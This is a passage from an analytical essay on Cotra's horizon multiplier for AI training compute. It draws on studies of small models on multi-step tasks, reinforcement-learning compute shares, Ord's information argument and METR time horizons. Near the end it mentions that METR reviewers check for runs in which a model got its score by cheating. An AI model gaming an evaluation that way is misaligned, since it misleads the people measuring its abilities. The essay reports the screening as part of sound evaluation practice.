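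The other interpretation is that Cotra's formula already treated these skills as needing little compute. With a horizon of one second, an ordinary network of this size needs only about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, some 400 times less than Qwen3-0.6B received. The formula therefore predicts broad competence at short tasks, and only a failure would have been evidence against it. Cotra cited Microsoft's GPT-C, which had about 370 million parameters and was already completing programmers' code in 2020, as a short-horizon model doing useful work. Liquid AI recommends its 350-million-parameter model for extracting data and calling other software, which are also short tasks.

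This second interpretation fits the evidence better. Cotra wanted samples lasting years for one ability, learning unfamiliar subjects over months as efficiently as people do. MMLU and GSM8K don't test that, since a model can do well on them with knowledge it already has, and having read 100,000 times as much as a well-read person helps. That much reading doesn't show that the model learns slowly once trained, because it might then learn by a faster method than the one used to train it, but the scores provide no evidence that it does.

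The small models do rule out a broader claim, which Cotra didn't make, that a model needs long samples to become useful across many subjects. Qwen3-0.6B is barely better than guessing on GPQA, but that must be mostly because of its size rather than its one-token feedback, since Qwen3-32B had the same text and the same kind of feedback and scored nearly 50%. A horizon effect is therefore worth suspecting only on tasks where larger models in the same family also fail.

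## Small language models on tasks with many steps

Long chains of simple steps are a better test for a horizon effect than exam questions, because much larger models fail at them too. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues found that a model with 32 billion parameters made a mistake within 15 steps of simple addition more than half the time. Other researchers have since trained far smaller models directly on tasks with many steps, often with good results. Most failures at this length seem to come from too little training on long tasks, though model size still matters on some of these tasks.

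### Adding up numbers

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task that required no planning and no outside knowledge, so that the model only had to carry out the steps. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names one word, and the model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

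The experiment used Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models had to answer without reasoning first. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of them, reached turn 15 without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. Larger models lasted more turns, and the gains from size did not appear to shrink.

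The smallest models that Sinha and colleagues tested have over five times as many parameters as the genome has bytes. They made mistakes even on the first turn, so Qwen3-0.6B, which wasn't tested, would probably do worse.

The difficulty seems to be keeping track of a running total while doing something else. Models could look up numbers or add pairs of them almost perfectly over many turns. Their accuracy slowly declined when they had to add each new number to their own previous total, and it fell faster when they also had to look the number up. The larger models therefore didn't need to be better at the separate operations to have an advantage, and they didn't need to know more, since the prompt supplies everything.

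Step-by-step reasoning made a large difference. Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn and measured how many they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even a model with about a trillion parameters could add no more than six. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while R1, a version of it trained to reason, could add over 100. GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, reached 2,176. Taking a majority vote over many quick answers, with about as many tokens in total, helped much less, because voting can't break one hard step into many easy ones as reasoning does.

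### How errors compound

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake makes the whole task fail, it completes n steps with probability p^n. Its success rate falls to 50% at ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step.

| Accuracy per step | Success at 10 steps | Success at 100 steps | Success at 1,000 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
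| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but makes the tasks it can complete ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. By the same arithmetic, overtraining a small model could noticeably lengthen the tasks it can complete if its accuracy per step is already high, even though the extra tokens improve its predictions only slightly.

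The calculation also means that failure on a long task is weak evidence for any particular cause. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will fail most 100-step tasks, even if its training was ideal in every other way. To find a separate effect of short-horizon training, we need to see a model do worse on long tasks than we would expect from its accuracy on single steps.

### When the steps are not independent

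Real models depart from this calculation in both directions. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn of the addition task, but a 50% success rate at turn 15 implies an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn, so its accuracy must have fallen during the run.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Accuracy fell further as they added mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a series of wrong answers with another wrong answer. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but mistakes in the history still made them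 less accurate.

However, self-conditioning can't explain the short error-free runs, because a model's history contains no mistakes to imitate until it makes its first one. The early failures must come from the ordinary error rate and the growing length of the text. Self-conditioning matters on tasks where the model could still recover from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on more realistic tests and judged that about 48% of those on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, resembled self-conditioning, as did about 33% of those on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They acknowledge that deciding which steps count as mistakes on these tasks is partly a matter of opinion.

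Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get answers right instead of continuing the text. They may also have worked out each turn afresh because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history. Showing non-reasoning models only the most recent turns also helped, which supports the second explanation, but this works only if the model doesn't need the older information. *LUMINA* (2026), which tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in simulated environments, found that cutting the history helped smaller models but could hurt larger ones.

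Two other studies also found that models struggle with long sequences. In *R-Horizon* (2025), reasoning models did much worse on chains of linked problems than their results on single problems predicted, and they often failed to notice mistakes in earlier problems. In *LEAD* (2026), models given the complete strategy for a puzzle still failed when solving it took many steps. Their results were stable only when the puzzle was divided into smaller parts.

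Other departures make long tasks easier than p^n suggests. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 98.1% on the other half. Its average accuracy is 99%, but it completes 53% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%, because most of its mistakes fall in the harder half. Correcting mistakes helps even more. If a model with 99% accuracy corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and its success rate at 100 steps rises to about 90%.

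### Training small models on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues say their results describe current models and might change with training on the task. Reinforcement learning on ALFWorld is a good test of this. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) limited episodes to 50 turns in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. *SAPO* (2026) gives results for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, twice the genome's figure. With only a prompt that asked it to reason and act, the model completed 12.8% of ALFWorld tasks. After reinforcement learning, it completed between 70% and 87%, depending on the method. On WebShop, its success rate rose from 11% to between 52% and 65%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are far larger but had no such training, completed 48% and 60% of the ALFWorld tasks.

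The gains aren't always this large. *RLCSD* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld with at most 30 steps per episode, and its success rate rose by only five points, to 48%. The two sets of results come from different models and methods, and perhaps different limits, so they don't show why one gain was so much larger.

Some of the improvement also has little to do with the length of the task. An untrained model may fail because it doesn't know which commands the simulation accepts or how to heat an egg in it, and it could learn these things from short tasks. The rise from 13% to 87% shows that a model with 1.5 billion parameters is large enough for the task, but not how much of the initial failure came from a lack of training on long tasks.

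Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained a model smaller than the genome. They started with a Qwen2.5 model that had half a billion parameters and was already trained on about 18 trillion tokens of text, or about 36,000 per parameter. They then trained it separately on three simple games, in episodes of up to five turns and ten actions. After this training, it solved 20.7% of puzzles in Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, and 21.5% in FrozenLake, where the player crosses slippery ice. Qwen2.5-72B, more than 100 times larger, solved 19.5% and 23.8% without training on the games, and GPT-4o solved about 27% of each.

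Size doesn't seem to be the main reason these scores are low. Versions with three and seven billion parameters did only slightly better on the two games after the same kind of training. In FrozenLake, a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time, so with ten moves even a good player will often fail. But the larger versions did much better on a game about choosing between two named options, where knowledge of language was more useful.

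Training was also unstable. The model's scores often improved and then collapsed, as its reasoning shrank to a few fixed phrases that had once earned rewards. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. They delayed or prevented it by training only on the starting positions where the results of repeated attempts varied most. The training method causes such collapses, although they would look like limits on what a small model can learn.

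Much smaller models can do well if they specialise. In *ZeroHero* (2026), Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues trained agents with 5 to 50 million parameters from random values, without any general text. Each agent first learned to imitate a large language model's successful episodes, then improved through reinforcement learning in the same environment. One environment was a version of ALFWorld in which the request leaves something out, such as where to put an object, and the agent has to ask. The agent can make up to 60 decisions per episode. An agent with about five million parameters completed 74.4% of new tasks, compared with 67.9% for the 26-billion-parameter model it had imitated.

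Crafter, a survival game with 22 possible achievements, requires longer sequences. To collect a diamond, the player has to make progressively better tools while staying alive. Agents of all three sizes averaged between 8.6 and 8.7 achievements after imitation alone. Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect than size. It took another agent, with 12.6 million parameters and a view of the screen, from 9.0 to 18.5 achievements over 50 million decisions, but only to 19.2 after a billion. GPT-6 Astra averaged 16.9 on a text version without special training, though the test conditions differed.

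Each agent can play only one game, even after training on a billion decisions, which would take a person 32 years at one per second. These agents show that a few million parameters can hold a strategy for a fairly long task, but the genome anchor requires a model that can learn new tasks efficiently.

### How long the training episodes should be

Longer training episodes help only up to a point. *Elastic Horizon* trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, about 9 and 19 times the genome's figure, on two tests of software use. In AppWorld, the agent does chores across nine simulated apps, such as a shop and an email service. In BFCL, it carries out requests by calling the right functions. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise.

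The researchers first trained separate 7-billion-parameter models with limits of between 10 and 80 steps per episode. In AppWorld, the score on the best of eight attempts rose from about 17% with a limit of 10 to about 60% with a limit of 30, and then stopped improving. In BFCL, the plateau began at about 20 steps. Higher limits kept increasing the compute used and sometimes made training unstable.

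The method adjusts the limit automatically. It finds the length that 90% of recent successful episodes stay within, adds ten steps, and gradually moves the limit toward that number. It scored better than every fixed limit and rising schedule tested. For the larger model on AppWorld, it also used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step in the middle of training.

Most AppWorld tasks that these models could solve needed no more than 30 steps, so allowing more steps didn't help. The plateau therefore isn't evidence that horizon length stops mattering beyond 30 steps. Longer tasks would presumably need longer episodes.

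### Size, training or accumulated errors

A small model might fail at long tasks because it has too few parameters, because it had too little training on long tasks, or because errors accumulate whatever its size and training. A researcher can test for the first cause by giving two models of different sizes the same training, and for the second by comparing two models of the same size, only one of which was trained on long tasks. If the third cause is responsible, success will keep falling as tasks get longer, even after training on long tasks, at about the rate implied by the model's accuracy on short ones.

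*Elastic Horizon* provides the first two comparisons at once, although its untrained models had no training on short versions of the tasks either. The table gives average success rates.

| Model | AppWorld, before training | AppWorld, after | BFCL, before | BFCL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.1% | 39.5% | 30.1% | 71.6% |
| 14 billion parameters | 18.0% | 77.9% | 41.6% | 73.6% |

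Training made a large difference everywhere. On BFCL it almost removed the gap between the two models, so the smaller one had mostly lacked training. On AppWorld the gap grew from 16 points to 38. Size limited the smaller model there, at least with this amount of training, even though its parameter count is far above the genome's.

The best evidence on the second cause comes from a model with only 100 million parameters. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained it from scratch on invented crafting tasks, so they could control exactly which tasks it had seen. In each task, the model combines materials according to recipes to make a target item. Short tasks took one to five steps, medium tasks six to eight, and long tasks at least nine.

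A model trained only on short tasks solved 93% of them in at least one of eight attempts, but under 1% of medium tasks and no long ones. Training on every medium task as well raised the figure for long tasks to 2.7%. Adding 5% of the long examples raised it to 11%, and adding half of them raised it to 79%. Every model had the same number of parameters and training steps.

The short-task model failed on longer tasks far more often than compounding errors can explain. It succeeded in about 90% of individual attempts at tasks averaging three steps, which implies an accuracy of 96.5% per step. At that rate it should have completed nearly 80% of tasks with seven steps and 70% of those with ten, but it completed 0.4% and 0%. The model hadn't learned to connect the steps in sequences longer than those it had seen, and examples of longer sequences largely fixed this without any more parameters.

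Errors still accumulated after the better training, but much more slowly. With half of the long examples included, models succeeded in 98% of individual attempts at short tasks, 88% at medium ones and 75% at long ones. These rates correspond to between 97% and 99.5% accuracy per step, with the lowest accuracy on the longest tasks. Reasoning helped, as it did in the addition task. Models that wrote out how each action would change their materials did 46 points better on long tasks than models that only named the next action.

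The quality of the examples mattered as well. When the training set had two kinds of flawed example for every kind of good one, the model solved 45% of short tasks and almost none of the longer ones. Ordinary text is full of flawed accounts of how people did things, so a small model could be trained on trillions of tokens and still get few good examples of a long task.

The kind of long training these models received matters for Cotra's multiplier. Men and colleagues supplied complete solutions and the model got feedback on every token, so although it lacked examples of long tasks, it never had to wait for the result of one. Foster and colleagues studied this kind of imitation, in which a longer task doesn't necessarily require more demonstrations. The agents in *Elastic Horizon* learned from a single reward at the end of an episode, which is closer to a long sample in Cotra's sense. Men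 and colleagues found that this kind of feedback worked under fewer conditions than token-by-token feedback from a teacher model, particularly when tasks were long and the earlier training data was poor.

All of these tasks are short by the genome anchor's standards. A person could add up 15 numbers in a minute or two and would probably finish most ALFWorld chores within several minutes. If one sample lasts ten minutes, the horizon multiplier is 600, compared with 170 million for the anchor's median. A lack of samples that last years therefore can't explain why a small model fails at such tasks. Success after training is also limited evidence against the anchor, because developers could give these models many complete attempts at the task.

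The half-billion-parameter model in *RAGEN* practiced each game for at most 25,600 episodes, while Cotra's formula gives about 15 billion samples for a network of that size. The model's scores were modest, so it's unclear whether so few episodes are enough. The models in *Elastic Horizon* made larger gains in only 200 training steps, each on a batch of 16, which suggests that they had already learned most of what they needed in pretraining.

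A cleaner test at the genome's scale would use Qwen3-0.6B and a larger model from the same family. Researchers would train one copy of each only on short tasks and another on both short and long ones, then test all four on tasks longer than any they were trained on. None of these studies did this with a small model that had been trained on trillions of tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that no theory yet predicts how performance declines with length. It also notes that a model's own reliability is hard to separate from that of the software around it, so the four copies would need to use identical software.

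## Pretraining on text followed by training on long tasks

Developers usually train a language model on text first and on longer tasks afterwards, and the longer tasks make up a tiny share of its samples. Cotra's multiplier depends on the average length of a sample, so this kind of training could keep the effective horizon close to one token. The training would avoid most of the compute that the genome anchor estimates if the model can learn what it needs from a small number of long samples.

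### How the mix of samples sets the average

Cotra considers three views of the mix of short- and long-horizon training. In one, short-horizon training dominates, predicting what comes next teaches the model nearly everything it needs, and the average sample is about one token long.

If long-horizon training dominates, a noticeable share of the samples, perhaps 1% or 10%, has to go to important long behaviours, above all learning complex skills over months or years. Suppose 1% of samples last a year and the rest last one second. The average sample then lasts 3.65 days, and nearly all the compute goes to the long samples. For the average to be two seconds, only about one sample in 32 million could last a year.

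In Cotra's remaining view, the number of samples falls off with length, because short skills carry over to longer tasks but only partly. She lets horizons rise in tenfold steps from one second to a billion seconds, or 32 years. A fraction q of the samples goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The longest horizon gets everything left over. The average in seconds is

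H = q × [1 + 10(1 − q) + 10²(1 − q)² + … + 10⁸(1 − q)⁸] + 10⁹(1 − q)⁹

Cotra gives the averages for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8, and the same formula gives the others in the table.

| q | Share of samples that last 32 years | Average horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds |

Samples at each step last ten times as long as those at the step before, but there are only 1 − q times as many. At q = 0.9 the two effects cancel, so every step takes about the same compute. At lower values of q, the longest samples take most of the compute, and the average horizon depends heavily on the longest horizon included. With a limit of three years instead of 32, the average horizon for q = 0.2 falls from 4.4 years to under seven months.

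Training can include a huge number of long samples even when the average horizon is 15 minutes. If a brain-sized network trains on 6.5 × 10^14 samples and one in two million is long, it trains on 330 million samples of 32 years each. The genome anchor also gives a short average horizon if the genome indicates only the number of long samples. The average is then about 200 seconds, which is within Cotra's short-horizon range.

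Cotra at first found it most intuitive that long-horizon training would dominate, but she ended up very uncertain. She thought that different intuitions about the mix of text pretraining and long-horizon training explained much of the disagreement over when transformative AI would arrive.

### Cotra's routes to a shorter horizon

Imitating experts and rewarding promising actions both rely on people's knowledge of what works in the long run. Cotra adds that supplying this knowledge might take little human effort. Developers can train a separate network, a reward model, to predict how much people would approve of an action. If judging an action takes far fewer parameters than choosing one, a modest number of human ratings is enough to train the reward model, which can then score the larger model's actions as often as necessary. This helps only where people can already tell which actions will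 turn out well, and nobody can do that reliably for the first week of a five-year research programme.

A model could also learn to make long decisions by combining short steps. People who sold a company can usually break their reasoning into such steps. For example, the offer was good because the company was worth less than that, and it was worth less because it would have needed many more users to justify the price. A model could learn each kind of step separately, chain many of them together and then learn to imitate the final result directly. DeepMind trained its game-playing program AlphaZero in roughly this way, by having a network imitate the results of its own search. Today's reasoning models also write out short steps, and in experiments by Sinha and colleagues this let them do much longer sums. But their developers often reward only the final answer, so part of the training still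 has a horizon as long as the whole chain.

Some behaviours learned on short tasks might also generalise to longer ones. Cotra expects that a large enough model trained on arithmetic problems of increasing size would eventually solve much larger ones, because applying the rules of arithmetic is the most natural way to do well on all of them. The small model that Men and colleagues trained on short crafting tasks didn't generalise this way, but that is weak evidence about large models.

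Finally, long behaviours may be simple enough to learn from a few examples, as in Cotra's case of the agent that learns to walk left. With a million one-step samples and ten samples of 10,000 steps, the average horizon is 1.1 steps. With a thousand of the long samples, it is about 11. Cotra thinks OpenAI's Dota system may have learned this way. The system beat people mainly through fast, precise fighting, and its strategy over the whole game was only mediocre, so it may have needed fewer long samples than short ones.

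Cotra imagined developers combining these routes. They would start with work that gives feedback within hours or days, find that much of what the model learned over five minutes carries over to days, and use a small number of day-long samples to teach it the rest. She expected this to take a lot of infrastructure and experience, and thought a horizon of a few minutes was more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020.

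### The case for cheap fine-tuning

In an online discussion with Kokotajlo, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah described a simple way to get a short average horizon. Developers would do most of the training on text, then fine-tune the model on the long task that matters, using negligible compute. Kokotajlo agreed and thought people learn in much the same way. Shah called this an important reason to take short horizons seriously, but still gave them less weight (30%) than medium ones (40%).

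Shah later tried to estimate the saving, using a scaling law measured on models that had read ordinary text before learning to write code:

D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters, and D_T is the amount of extra fine-tuning data that pretraining replaces. Shah assumed a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters that needs 10^13 samples, each ten million times longer than a pretraining sample. Without pretraining, training on these samples would take ten million times as much compute as a short-horizon run. Larger models gain more from pretraining, so Shah calculated that using a model about 1,200 times larger would reduce the total to about 600,000 times the compute of the short-horizon run, about a sixteenth of the compute needed without pretraining.

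This leaves out the extra compute that a larger model needs. A model 1,200 times larger takes about 1,200 times as much compute for every second of long training, which more than cancels the saving. If we include that compute, the best choice is to keep the original size, and pretraining then replaces only about 13% of the long samples. Shah warned that the calculation was very rough and that a law for code might not apply to long tasks or to such large models. Still, it shows that the argument depends on strong transfer, because fine-tuning takes little compute only if pretraining reduces the need for long samples far more than this law implies.

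Cotra moved towards short horizons in 2022, mainly because she had changed her mind about what a transformative model would have to do. She now thought automating most AI research work might be enough, since that would speed up progress until later models could do the rest. Such a model might not have to learn new skills very efficiently. There is a great deal of code to train on, and finished code reveals much of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that led to it.

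She also gave significant weight to the new hypothesis that training a transformative model would take about as much compute as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. She thought this would most likely involve some reinforcement learning, with orders of magnitude less data than pretraining, which is very close to Shah's proposal. This hypothesis and several other changes raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median date to about 2040.

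But she hadn't seen much evidence that developers could train a model to learn efficiently over long periods with less compute than she had estimated. Her update therefore makes long samples less necessary but doesn't reduce the compute each one takes. She wanted to see a model that trained on several video games and then learned to play a new one decently within a few hours. This is close to what the game-playing models of 2026 can do, though usually in minutes.

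### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the part of current training most like Cotra's long samples, because the model often acts for thousands of tokens before it gets a reward. It used to take very little of the compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU hours, or about 0.2%, for all training after pretraining and context extension. That training also benefited from compute used elsewhere, because DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills from its R1 models into V3.

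R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained soon afterwards, took 100,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts that at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. It also reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. The starting amounts aren't stated, so these increases don't show what share of total training compute went to reinforcement learning.

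GPU hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share in FLOP, the unit Cotra uses. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes that developers get 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, R1-Zero's 3.75% becomes about 2%.

The highest figure from 2026 comes second-hand from *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing firm Digital Applied. According to the post, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed that it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model, after increasing the reinforcement learning twentyfold. The post concludes that the same is true at frontier laboratories generally, but one specialised coding model is poor evidence for that.

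Comparable shares for the leading models of late 2026 don't appear to be public, and outside analysts disagree about which way the shares are moving. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who write about the AI industry for SemiAnalysis, thought in January that the laboratories were concentrating on reinforcement learning and getting major gains from it. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expected a large increase in training compute during 2026, with most of it probably going to pretraining.

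The average horizon barely changes even if reinforcement learning takes a large share of the compute. Pretraining on trillions of tokens provides so many one-token samples that the number of reinforcement learning episodes is negligible in comparison. If half of the compute goes to reinforcement learning, the average sample is about two tokens long, and at 90% it is about ten. Shah was therefore right that a developer can add long training and keep the average short. But the average doesn't show whether the developer has included enough long samples, because it would be just as short if the model learned nothing from them.

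### How long the episodes are

Khatri and colleagues normally allowed 16,384 tokens per attempt at a maths problem, including the problem itself, and also tested a limit of 32,768. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), which trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to plan trips, limited each attempt to 30,000 tokens and 60 uses of outside tools. A model trained on 1,000 practice tasks, with eight attempts at each task in each of five passes, got about 40,000 episodes.

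In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that frontier laboratories rarely publish their episode lengths, and he works from what outsiders can observe. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord guesses that an episode would require more than a million output tokens for tasks at the limit of o3's ability, which took people about an hour and a half.

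At 3.2 tokens per subjective second, a million tokens is about three and a half days. This is a million times longer than a one-token sample and about 550 times shorter than the genome anchor's median horizon. If laboratories train on episodes of that length, they have covered about two-thirds of the distance from one token to the median horizon on a logarithmic scale.

The remaining third greatly affects the number of samples. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it on another 14.8 trillion would roughly double its training compute, and the table gives the number of episodes that would fit into those additional tokens.

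| Length of an episode | Subjective time | Number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 tokens | 85 minutes | 900 million |
| 1 million tokens | 3.6 days | 15 million |
| 550 million tokens | 5.5 years | 27,000 |

The genome anchor's median implies about 1.7 billion samples, each five and a half years long. For fine-tuning at that length to take little compute, it would have to succeed with about 60,000 times fewer samples. A single episode would take more than two months at 100 tokens per second, so developers could make very few sequential updates, however many chips they had.

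Much shorter tasks do allow reductions of this size. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters for 7,400 steps. At their usual 768 attempts per step, that is about 5.7 million attempts, while Cotra's formula gives 140 billion samples for a model of that size. The model's results on new problems kept improving during the run. Pretraining must have replaced most of the samples the formula requires, which is good evidence for strong transfer at a horizon of about an hour. It is less clear that this carries over to other long tasks, because language models are pretrained on a great many worked solutions to maths problems.

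### Information per unit of compute

Ord's main argument is that a model can learn much less from each token in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. In pretraining, finding out the next token gives the model at most 16 bits of information, and more like 3 bits once it can predict most text fairly well. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, a whole episode gives at most one bit. An episode of 10,000 tokens therefore gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an episode of a million tokens gives at most 0.000001. Overall, Ord estimates that the model gets 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than in pretraining.

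An episode's result reaches the one-bit limit only when the model succeeds half of the time. If the model succeeds in 10% of episodes, the average result gives 0.47 bits, and at 1% it gives 0.08 bits, because most results are failures that were already expected. Long tasks that a model almost never completes therefore provide especially little information.

This is nearly the same idea as Cotra's multiplier. If a result provides the same amount of information however long the episode, an episode ten times longer gives a tenth as much information per unit of compute. On this account, the multiplier arises because each episode gets only one score, and developers could reduce it by scoring partial progress. Ord accepts this possibility but doubts that a model could usefully extract more than a few bits from such a score.

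The limits are also only upper bounds, and a model may learn much less than 3 bits from a token. Much of what it learns from text is of little use, such as the exact wording of a careless comment, and one bit about whether a plan worked can be far more useful. By Ord's measure, the 5.7 million attempts in the run by Khatri and colleagues provided at most 0.7 megabytes of information, a thousandth of what the human genome holds. This was enough to make the model noticeably better at maths.

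Ord thinks such successes occur because reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at one game at a time, and training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord expects models to improve at the tasks laboratories choose for training, with fewer unplanned improvements elsewhere. This hypothesis matters a lot for the genome anchor because Cotra wanted long samples to teach models to learn unfamiliar subjects, an ability that narrow improvements at familiar tasks wouldn't provide.

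### How the gains scale

Reinforcement learning might also become less effective as developers scale it up. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU hours to study this, and found that a model's pass rate on new problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and R is the rate after C units of training compute. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made 91% of its possible gain at ten times C_mid, and another tenfold increase in compute raises that only to 99%. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU hours of the longest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

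The ceiling depends on the method, the model and the length of the episodes. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that summarises the study, notes that longer episodes raise the ceiling but slow early progress. A larger model matched and then passed the eight-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. More practice therefore can't fully replace a better starting model or room for longer reasoning. Each curve also comes from repeated practice on one fixed set of problems, and new problems might raise the ceiling.

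Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's published results. Increasing reinforcement learning compute 10,000 times typically improves a model only as much as letting it use 100 times as much compute when it answers. Developers could make such increases because reinforcement learning started with very little compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about 1/27 as much compute as its pretraining, so 10,000 times as much would be 375 times its pretraining compute.

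In a reply, Epoch AI agrees that using more compute when answering is often the cheaper option, but considers the data on reinforcement learning limited and thinks that methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to do tasks that it couldn't do before, however long it thought. Low information per token doesn't explain a flat curve by itself, because a constant disadvantage, even a factor of 10,000, moves the whole curve towards higher compute without changing its slope. The slope would be lower only if information became scarcer during training faster than it does in pretraining.

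Progress in 2025 was compatible with diminishing returns to reinforcement learning when the pretrained model stays the same. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) offers this as one explanation for why progress was fast but fairly steady, when its author had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring a very large jump in software ability.

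A small-scale experiment supports that explanation. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of chess games, showed them examples of reasoning in chess moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model got a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. The researchers started reinforcement learning from different points in pretraining to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget.

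A small budget should go nearly all to pretraining. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and a one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern. If this holds for frontier models, the growth of reinforcement learning since 2024 is what we should expect from developers who divide their compute well, and doesn't imply that pretraining has stopped helping.

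The chess models also give some idea of what a model learns from rewards that arrive only at the end. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already chose most often. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced wrong ones. When a model had 16 attempts at each puzzle, reinforcement learning helped the larger models little, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. So rewards for whole solutions can teach something new, though much of their effect is to make existing abilities more reliable. The puzzles take only a few moves, and Shen and colleagues didn't test how the best share changes as solutions get longer, which would be the most useful measurement for judging Cotra's mix.

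## The growing length of software tasks that frontier models complete

Leading developers combine short and long training in this way, and their models can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. METR's time horizons are the best record of how quickly that ability grew. They make it hard to believe that, at least in software, a model needs training samples as long as the tasks it will later perform, though they don't measure Cotra's multiplier.

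### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable times.

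It then runs a model six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs in which the model got its score by cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, which can be written as

Success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

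*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. These imply a k of about 0.8, so the curve predicts 66% success on one-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour ones. If GPT-5 had the same 50% horizon but a constant risk of a fatal mistake per minute of work, it would complete only 9% of eight-hour tasks. The real curve is flatter because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. Among tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

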